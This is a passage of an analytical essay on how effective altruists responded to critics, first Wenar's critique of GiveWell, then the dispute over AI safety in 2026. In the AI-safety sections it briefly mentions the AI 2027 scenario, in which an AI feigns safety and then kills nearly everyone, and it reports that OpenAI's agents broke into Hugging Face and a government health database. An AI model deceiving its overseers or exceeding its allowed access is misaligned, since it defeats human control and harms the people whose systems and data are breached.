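One Forum member thought GiveWell was right not to, because a charity isn't responsible for a crime committed against it. This defense is awkward for EAs. When Wenar asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy, given that other people invented the bed net, Bentham's Bulldog replied that only whether the boy would have died without the donation mattered, not who got the credit. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter that the bandit is to blame if his victims would have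 lived had the charity not been there.

The better defense is that the deaths would hardly change the estimate. The same Forum member started from a cost of $4,559 per life saved and supposed, very pessimistically, that bandits would kill two people for every $100,000 donated. That amount saves about 22 lives, so subtracting the two deaths leaves 20 and raises the cost per life to about $5,000. (The member got $4,776, apparently by subtracting only one death.) Nobody has reported killings at anything like this rate. GiveWell could have included a small number for such deaths in its spreadsheet without changing its recommendation.

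The philosopher Chappell accused Wenar of omission bias, which means judging harm from acting more harshly than harm from not acting. Wenar had proposed a "dearest test" for big decisions, in which you look someone you love in the eye and say you would go ahead even if they were among those who might be hurt. Chappell objected that the test asks people to imagine the victims of a donation but not the children who die because nobody donated. He also thought the essay might lead to deaths by discouraging readers from giving, and wondered why this risk didn't seem to trouble Wenar.

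Many philosophers think that harming someone is worse than failing to help, so calling the asymmetry a "bias" takes a side in an old dispute. But the usual view concerns harm that you inflict yourself. A Forum commenter pointed out that if it also covered crimes that other people later commit, nobody could do anything. Since Wenar grants that giving to aid can be admirable, Chappell's argument is stronger on this point. But it doesn't settle whether GiveWell's numbers are right, because someone can be obliged to give and still have a bad estimate of what the gift will do.

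### Nets that people use for fishing

Wenar complained that GiveWell had "said nothing" as scientists published more studies on the possible harms of fishing with bed nets. One worry is that people who fish with a net aren't sleeping under it, so nets might save fewer lives than GiveWell thinks. Another is that fine-meshed nets treated with insecticide might damage the fisheries that poor people depend on.

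Bentham's Bulldog answers the first worry well, with a point taken from the *Vox* journalists Kelsey Piper and Dylan Matthews. Researchers measure the effect of nets by giving them to randomly chosen villages and comparing death rates with villages that got none. They count everyone in the villages that received nets, including households that never hung them up, so the results already reflect misuse. In one of these trials, in Kenya, people used about 66% of the nets as intended. A review of five trials by the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence, found that nets cut child deaths from all causes by 17%, saving 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected.

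The estimate would therefore be too high only if people misuse nets more today than they did in the trials. If use had been 66% in all five trials, as it was in Kenya, and had since fallen to 50%, a proportional drop in benefit would reduce the number of lives saved per 1,000 children from 5.6 to about 4.2. Matthews reports that about 68% of nets are hanging where they should be when the Against Malaria Foundation sends people to check, 6 to 11 months after handing them out. Piper gives 80% to 90% after half a year. Both figures are at least as good as the Kenyan one, so they give no reason to lower the estimate, though use declines as nets age.

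Scott Alexander replied to Wenar in a Reddit comment that people misuse only 1% of nets. Somebody then asked in *anonymousturtle's quick takes* where the number came from. The articles Alexander linked reported that 65% to 90% of nets were in use, depending on the study, but didn't explain what had happened to the rest, which may have been used for fishing or may have been in storage. The defense of GiveWell doesn't need the 1% figure, and it was a mistake to rely on it.

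Matthews was a little careless too. He multiplied the Cochrane result by the 282 million nets distributed in 2022 and got 1.58 million lives saved in a year. That estimate is right only if each net protects one child and children still die at the same rate as in the trials.

The second worry is closer to what Wenar wrote, and the trials can't settle it. They would detect hunger or poisoning in the villages that got nets if it killed children during the study. They wouldn't detect a fish stock that collapses ten years later, or a village downstream that loses its catch. Piper wrote that researchers had only recently begun to look for harm and hadn't measured any. Matthews quoted scientists who found "a complete lack of data" on the risks of insecticide leaching from nets, and who noted that tropical freshwater fisheries had collapsed before nets became common. Bentham's Bulldog asserts that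 GiveWell looked into the claims and found them unconvincing, but nobody could have ruled out the harm with so little data.

If 1,000 nets each protect one child and families use 100 of them for fishing, those 100 nets would have to cause 5.6 deaths to cancel the 5.6 lives saved, or about one death for every 18 nets. That seems very unlikely, especially since the fish also feed people. The harm to fisheries is unknown, which is a good reason to pay for research but not to stop giving out nets.

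Wenar's claim about health workers raises a similar problem. He cited evidence that infant mortality can rise when charities hire staff away from government clinics. Bentham's Bulldog replied that GiveWell relies on randomized trials, and that these show the benefits outweigh such harms. But a trial might miss the harm done when a nurse leaves a clinic in another district. If her clinic was in one of the comparison villages, more children might die there, and the charity would look more effective than it was.

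### Whether donors should answer to the poor

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2024), in *Leif Wenar's criticisms of effective altruism*, chose which points to answer better than most who replied. He ignored the insults and reduced the essay to two claims: that charities GiveWell recommends have bad effects as well as good ones, and that nobody can be certain which effects they will have. He accepted that evaluators should be open about this, but didn't think it was a reason to give up on them.

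Pettigrew was less persuaded by Wenar's alternative. Near the end of his essay, Wenar praised a friend, the surfing philosopher Aaron James, who had helped people he knew on an Indonesian island and tried to shift power to them. Pettigrew answered that most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty, so people who helped only those they knew would abandon many of those suffering most.

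Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, agreed with much of this but thought Pettigrew had left out an important part of Wenar's case, which is that aid predictably provides careers for people in aid agencies and distorts local incentives and power, even when nobody can tell whether it helps the poor. Schliesser also denied that EA wins for lack of an alternative. South Korea went from very poor to very wealthy within a generation, and he was fairly confident that foreign charity wasn't among the main causes. He thought donors learn from Singer's pond to ignore borders, history and political institutions. He contrasted EAs with Jeremy Bentham's nineteenth-century followers, who campaigned for free trade, education and representative government.

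This is a strong criticism of EA, but it's mostly Schliesser's. He found it odd that Wenar left out international institutions, since Wenar had written a book, *Blood Oil*, about the trade rules that enrich tyrants. A reader called Matt replied that Wenar's view was plainly political and that nobody should read the story about James as a plan for everyone. Schliesser still thought the story described one person's heroic effort in a faraway place. Another commenter, Chris Armstrong, applied the argument to *Blood Oil*. Wenar had proposed in the book that rich countries stop buying resources from tyrants, and Armstrong said, with Schliesser's agreement, that Wenar didn't engage with the large literature on how such measures hurt the poor. A third commenter, John Q, had already accused Wenar of listing bad consequences indiscriminately to see which would persuade readers, and admitted he hadn't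 read the essay when he did so.

Pettigrew's reply rebuts the idea that people should help only those they know, but a donor in California can be accountable to people in Malawi without moving there, for instance by giving them a say in whether a program continues. GiveDirectly, which gives poor people cash to spend as they choose, comes close to what Wenar seems to want, and several EAs were disappointed that he didn't discuss it. One suspected he would have pointed to the charity's losses in the Congo, where local staff stole money meant for recipients. Another rightly called Wenar's talk of empowerment vague. Still, none of these replies explained what someone harmed by a recommended charity could do about it, and this seems to be the strongest of Wenar's points that nobody really answered.

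### A dispute about whether to listen

Wenar followed the essay with *Open Letter to Young EAs*, a 17-page letter on the EA Forum. He repeated some of his complaints, dismissed some of his critics as "extreme", and then gave practical advice for students. In the comments, one reader reminded the others that a downvote would push the letter off the home page, so fewer people could judge it for themselves. Another thought people should simply vote on its merits.

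A more sympathetic commenter argued that judging outsiders' criticism on its merits is misleading. Insiders easily spot an outsider's mistakes about EA, but they struggle to recognize a point EA has never considered, because it will sound irrelevant, as the most useful feedback often does at first. The opposing commenter accepted this in principle but thought that EA had in practice improved mostly through argument among its members and people close to the movement, whereas critics like Wenar had made people tribal and taken up their attention.

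Wenar's view that donors claim too much credit was a good test case for steelmanning. The sympathetic commenter saw a real problem behind it. If five parties are each necessary to save one child's life, each can truthfully say that the child would have died without them, but adding up their claims gives five lives saved. A movement that totals its impact this way will exaggerate it. A third participant, who had already published a critique of the *Wired* essay, doubted that Wenar meant this, and thought he "simply happened to say something that vaguely reminds you of your own" better idea. The sympathetic commenter had learned something useful about double-counting, but it was no evidence that Wenar understood the problem, which is the trouble with steelmanning that Bensinger warned about.

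The same skeptic saw much more value in criticism by Michael Nielsen, Nuño Sempere and Benjamin Ross Hoffman, a blogger who has written at length against GiveWell. It's a good list, but EAs had already heard from Nielsen and Sempere, who had both won prizes in the 2022 contest.

### Waiting for a better critic

titotal, the Forum member who had argued with Elmore about criticism, explained in a 2024 post called "Motivation gaps" why critics like Wenar are so common. A careful critique takes a great many hours. People who believe in EA will gladly spend them, and some are paid to. Somebody who thinks EA is mildly mistaken has other things to do. The people left to write against it are mostly those who dislike it intensely, and they tend to be hostile and to skip the reading. Religion works in a similar way, since believers go from door to door and hardly any atheists do.

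If titotal is right, EA would attract a lot of bad criticism whether or not it was badly wrong, so the bad criticism is hardly evidence in its favor. Anyone who ignores Wenar until a fairer critic makes the same complaints could then wait a very long time. They would do better to pay for such a critic, as the 2022 contest tried to, or to search the hostile essays for claims worth checking. Hostility can also help, because few people would follow one of MacAskill's footnotes back to a set of interviews unless they disliked him. As someone in the thread under Wenar's letter remarked, people who want EA to look bad may be good at finding its faults.

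The argument doesn't fit every critic. David Thorstad has professional reasons to write careful papers against EA, and he does. But people in AI safety had also noticed a shortage of good critics. In *AI #58*, his newsletter from the week after Wenar's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote "We need better critics" above the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's request for smart skeptics of AI's capabilities. Mowshowitz added that good critics were also scarce among people who dismiss concerns about AI safety. He quoted a joke that an unscrupulous person could best get attention by posing as a smart, good-faith critic of EA or AI safety.

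There's no sign that GiveWell changed an estimate, a grant or its front page because of Wenar. The Happier Lives Institute's critique of deworming had more effect, but the Institute had named a particular assumption and explained what should replace it. Wenar gave GiveWell a list of possible harms without estimating their size. He was clearly right about the climate figure, but Founders Pledge had long since dropped that estimate. Even so, a climate specialist on the Forum complained that Founders Pledge's old calculation was still online without a warning, and that Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, was still linking to it when he last checked.

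## Which critics were answered in the 2026 dispute over AI safety

In September 2026, EA and AI safety drew critics far more powerful than Leif Wenar, a philosopher writing in a magazine. The new critics included the US government.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and posted a thread on X warning the public about AI. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the thread had 173 million views within three weeks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all endorsed finding ways to "pace" the most advanced AI, and many lawmakers called for regulation.

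The Trump administration instead attacked effective altruism and dismissed fears about AI. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a White House memo accused EAs of preferring to save "shrimp over families", and Trump's adviser David Sacks called EA-linked groups part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026), published in *Fortune*, traces the attacks to fears that regulation would help China and hurt the stock market. EAs were also an easy target because they were mostly left-leaning, white and male. The attacks may not have worked. A *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI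 destroying humanity, though Coxon's thread could explain that result just as well as a backlash against the attacks.

### The claim that the warnings are a corporate plot

One popular charge was that AI companies warn about AI's dangers for their own benefit. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of this charge and calls all of them clearly false. The first is that the warnings are advertising, because a product that could kill everyone sounds capable enough for office work. The second is that the companies want to distract people from nearer problems such as plagiarism and water use. The third, which he considers the most popular, is that they want regulatory capture, in which the government decides AI is too dangerous for most firms to build and bans all but a few big, well-connected ones from building it.

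His first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Two of the three scientists known as the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and runs a $3 billion AI company. Other people risked losing money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity.

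This is good evidence, with two small flaws. Alexander doesn't compare the academics' answers with those of company researchers, so his figures don't show that the academics are "just as worried". He also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although he has just mentioned that Hinton had quit Google. But the argument holds without either claim, because if so many independent researchers see a serious risk, the companies can't simply have made it up.

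The second argument is that the companies' leaders had these fears before they had companies. Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he didn't work in tech. By 2017 he was an ordinary employee at OpenAI, and he worried on a podcast about an arms race in which companies neglect safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

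So Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell a product. It's less clear what follows for the industry, because the story about Brockman suggests that people who cared mainly about winning were also involved, and Alexander says they usually got their way. Alexander's third argument is that any such plot would be "incredibly dumb", which counts against a deliberate scheme more than against unconscious self-interest.

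A better version of the charge is that companies' interests influence which dangers their leaders stress and which rules they propose, even if the leaders are sincere and there is no scheme. Alexander mostly answers the cruder, more common version, with good reason, because officials were repeating it and viral critiques can affect policy whatever their quality. But sincere people can be wrong, and Amodei would have left the same record from 2013 if his fears were mistaken. Only the evidence about independent experts is relevant to the danger itself, and it shows what they believe but not why.

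In the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston asked instead who was promoting the backlash. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets and sort them into nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Some had no known ties, and a few belonged to people on the left who dismiss the fears as industry hype.

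Knowing this is useful, particularly for a politician who thinks the anger is spontaneous. The timing proves little, though, because ordinary people would also have started arguing about AI safety after a thread with 173 million views. Johnston also uses the critics' own method, tracing the money behind the attacks as they trace the money behind the warnings. Neither approach shows whether AI is dangerous. Johnston concedes that well-funded safety groups deserve skepticism too.

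Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, responds to very weak criticisms, namely the Department of War's slogan and the line about shrimp. He replies that GiveWell has directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives, while the administration's cuts to foreign aid have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. This answers the charge that EAs don't care about people, but has no bearing on whether they are right about AI. He addresses that question more briefly, arguing that EAs warned a decade ago that AI might not follow our wishes, and that OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and an Australian government health database.

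Singer also credits EAs with inspiring the leaders of AI companies to call for a slower pace. Some of the better critics worry about that sort of influence. A commenter, Vasant Dhar, came closer to their concern, complaining that the EAs who run tech companies alternate between promising utopia, issuing warnings and punishing themselves.

Other EAs mostly replied by describing the movement. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) objects that people are judging it by its loudest minority, and says that many members, even in AI safety, don't think AI will kill us all. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't address whether the loud minority is right. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, was more modest. He told eNCA that the ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them in good faith, and that EAs could explain them better.

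### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate, telling him he had called people in AI safety "paranoid and preposterous" enough times. Pinker, a world-famous author, had been skeptical of AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He thinks formal debates reward zingers and turn a complex issue into a choice between two sides, and that people who like bets should bet on verifiable predictions, not on an audience vote. He apologized for any inadvertent offense and said he admired Alexander immensely, but stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the one in which an AI built to make paperclips uses our bodies as raw material.

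Pinker also set out four arguments, which Alexander promised to answer in order. This was a better start than most replies to Wenar had made, because Pinker himself had chosen which of his claims mattered. The first is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to humans to an omniscient machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

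In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that he needs no such theory. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass us. Progress will level off eventually, he says, but nobody has a compelling reason to think it will do so just below the human level. He adds that psychologists have found a general factor behind different mental abilities in people, rats and other primates, and that AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

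He then reviews Pinker's record. By his account, Pinker doubted in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much smarter. In a 2022 debate, Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail at problems such as adding one trophy to two, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". GPT-4 could add the trophies, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It seems fair to judge Pinker by his own predictions, since he had asked for verifiable ones.

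This is a strong answer to half of the argument. Alexander's case doesn't require an omniscient AI, so Pinker was attacking a more extreme view than Alexander holds. But the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-6 doesn't settle whether the need for observation and experiment will hold AI back. Mathematics is a poor place to look for that limit because proving a theorem doesn't require a laboratory. A better test would require an AI to find out something about the world that no one had yet recorded.

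Alexander and Pinker argued at length about conduct. Alexander had accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people in AI safety are scared only because they are male and that nobody should trust them because they lead unconventional lives. Pinker answered that he had never called Alexander names and that one can attack an idea without attacking a person. Both points may be true, but the accusation was partly about what Pinker had boosted. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said he would have liked to read it aloud to him on a stage, asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence.

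Pinker used that taunt as the heading for the first part of his next essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026). The essay appeared on 23 November and takes about 52 minutes to read, compared with eight for his letter. It opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI pretends to be safe and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. This was a much better target than the paperclips, because an opponent had published it as a forecast. Pinker isn't quite fair to it, however. He remarks that 2027 is only six weeks away, but the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030.

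Pinker also objects to Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard written in Rand's voice, quotes Pinker as calling such numbers "moods with decimal points". Wenar made the same complaint about the climate figure, and it has some force, since nobody can check a one-time probability against a track record. But it doesn't show that the risk is small, and someone who thinks the risk is small also has a probability in mind.

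Robbins also noticed a disagreement that matters more than most of the insults. Pinker is reassured that AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control to AI. If Alexander is right, the power supply is little protection, because whoever could cut it off won't want to or won't be in charge. Evidence on how much authority companies give their AI agents would help show who is right. The two men seem closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins says that both think AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and that neither wants to ban it.

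### Two criticisms that few people answered

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agree with Alexander that AI is improving quickly, so he couldn't answer them by pointing to GPT-6. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announced a new research organization on 10 November and described its outlook with a chart. The chart plots how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks, meaning the laws, habits and organizations that slow change down.

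Kapoor and colleagues want to take seriously both AI's power and the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI executives take only the power seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's strongest critics expect the same, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. At the opposite extreme, people treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. Skeptics tend to stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues would also ask whether trials could be made faster.

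For AI safety, this means that alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is only one defense among several. The authors think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm. They also doubt some of the evidence for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own progress by doing AI research. Most tests of it use tasks that are easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. On this view, solving Navier–Stokes is weaker evidence than Alexander thinks, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a research program was worth starting.

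Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, had already compared AI to electricity and the internet. A critic could reply that bottlenecks slow down useful AI more than dangerous AI. For example, a hospital needs approval to use a new drug, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without needing anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably say that this is why resilience matters, and the dispute would then be about whether any society can be resilient against something much more capable than itself.

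That would be a good argument to have in public, but a search in early December 2026 found no reply from anyone in AI safety. The only response it found was *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026), in which a business adviser largely agrees with the essay and applies its idea to companies' approval chains and procurement rules. The essay was less than a month old at the time, and people who had argued with the 2025 version may have seen little new to answer.

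*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 19 November 2026) makes the better version of the corporate plot charge. Williams thinks EA is too entangled with the AI companies, and too willing to let AI inherit the future, to lead the resistance to them, and wants humanists to lead it instead. On this account, the warnings can be sincere, but the people giving them may be badly placed to act on them.

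EA does have ties to the leading AI companies. Forlini notes that many EAs work at them, often because they want to make AI safe. Holden Karnofsky, a leading EA, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, though her brother Dario now distances himself from the movement. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) expects Anthropic's stock market listing to bring EA billions of dollars. If so, people who depend on EA funding would have a reason to soften their criticism of the company. Sven Rone raised the same worry about FTX in a losing entry to the 2022 contest.

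Alexander's evidence meets this only in part. The cases of Coxon and Kokotajlo show that some people will give up a fortune to speak, but not how many keep quiet. A search found no substantive reply to Williams either, though Williams's article had been out for just over two weeks. Torres, who wrote the 2021 attack on longtermism, calls EA "a dangerous cult", which gives EAs an easy reason to ignore the point about money when Torres makes it. Rao is another outside critic, whose readership has overlapped with the movement's for nearly twenty years. He writes in *EA Safety* (2026) that he suspects its members regard him as "mostly harmless and ignorable".

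### Whether worried staff should quit

Alexander received the fullest replies of any critic when he criticized people on his own side. In "Against SURA", a post on LessWrong, he attacked the idea that the only ethical course is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defined this as the view that companies worried about alignment must stop building advanced AI even if their rivals continue, that their worried employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and that worried countries should restrict AI without waiting for others.

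Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He doubts that it will happen, so he also wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarizes the fallback in four steps:

1. The companies that care about alignment race to get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause.
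3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

If the careful people have all quit by then, nobody will be left to carry out the third step.

Mowshowitz (2026) answered Alexander in 18 parts in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Despite the rude title, he began by summarizing Alexander's claims, aiming to pass the Ideological Turing Test, the exercise that Bensinger recommended over steelmanning. He accepted the point that he and Alexander both considered the strongest, that a global pause is the best plan but an unlikely one. His main objection was that even if it might be a disaster for every careful person to leave, one more resignation with a public warning could help both plans. He said he wasn't sure of this.

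Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, complained that Alexander had argued against the wrong version of the proposal. Irving defends a version in which a company announces that it has stopped training more advanced models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody else stops. The alignment researchers keep their jobs, which removes most of the harm to Plan C. Irving says that Alexander admits deep in the post that he is arguing against a cruder version. If some people do hold that version, Alexander refuted a weak man rather than a straw man, but either way he did not refute the better proposal. Irving acknowledges that the better proposal has a difficulty too, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had responded.

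Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued from Alexander's own writings. In the 2010s Alexander had urged people to prefer methods that favor whoever is right, such as logical debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test, because any company can call itself the good guys and race. He concludes that in practice it is the same as the aggressive nationalism of some tech entrepreneurs. That goes a bit far, because Alexander wants a global pause first and the entrepreneurs don't. But if Alexander is right that the pause is unlikely, we would probably get the race.

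Sympathetic critics seem to get fuller answers. Within days of "Against SURA", two people in AI safety had written long replies that took its details seriously, whereas Kapoor and Williams seem to have got none. But sympathy may not be the only reason. Alexander is one of the most widely read writers in the movement, and Pinker, a famous outsider, also got a long answer, so people may be responding to fame as much as to sympathy. The question of quitting was also urgent for anyone with a job at Anthropic. And it takes less work to answer someone who shares most of your assumptions, just as titotal thought that writing a careful attack on a movement you don't belong to takes unusual motivation.

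Shared assumptions probably helped in another way. For *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Herd and cousin_it, two LessWrong writers who disagreed about a related question, exchanged statements in private and revised them until both were satisfied. They report that each convinced the other on many points. Pinker and Alexander, by contrast, wrote for an audience from the start.
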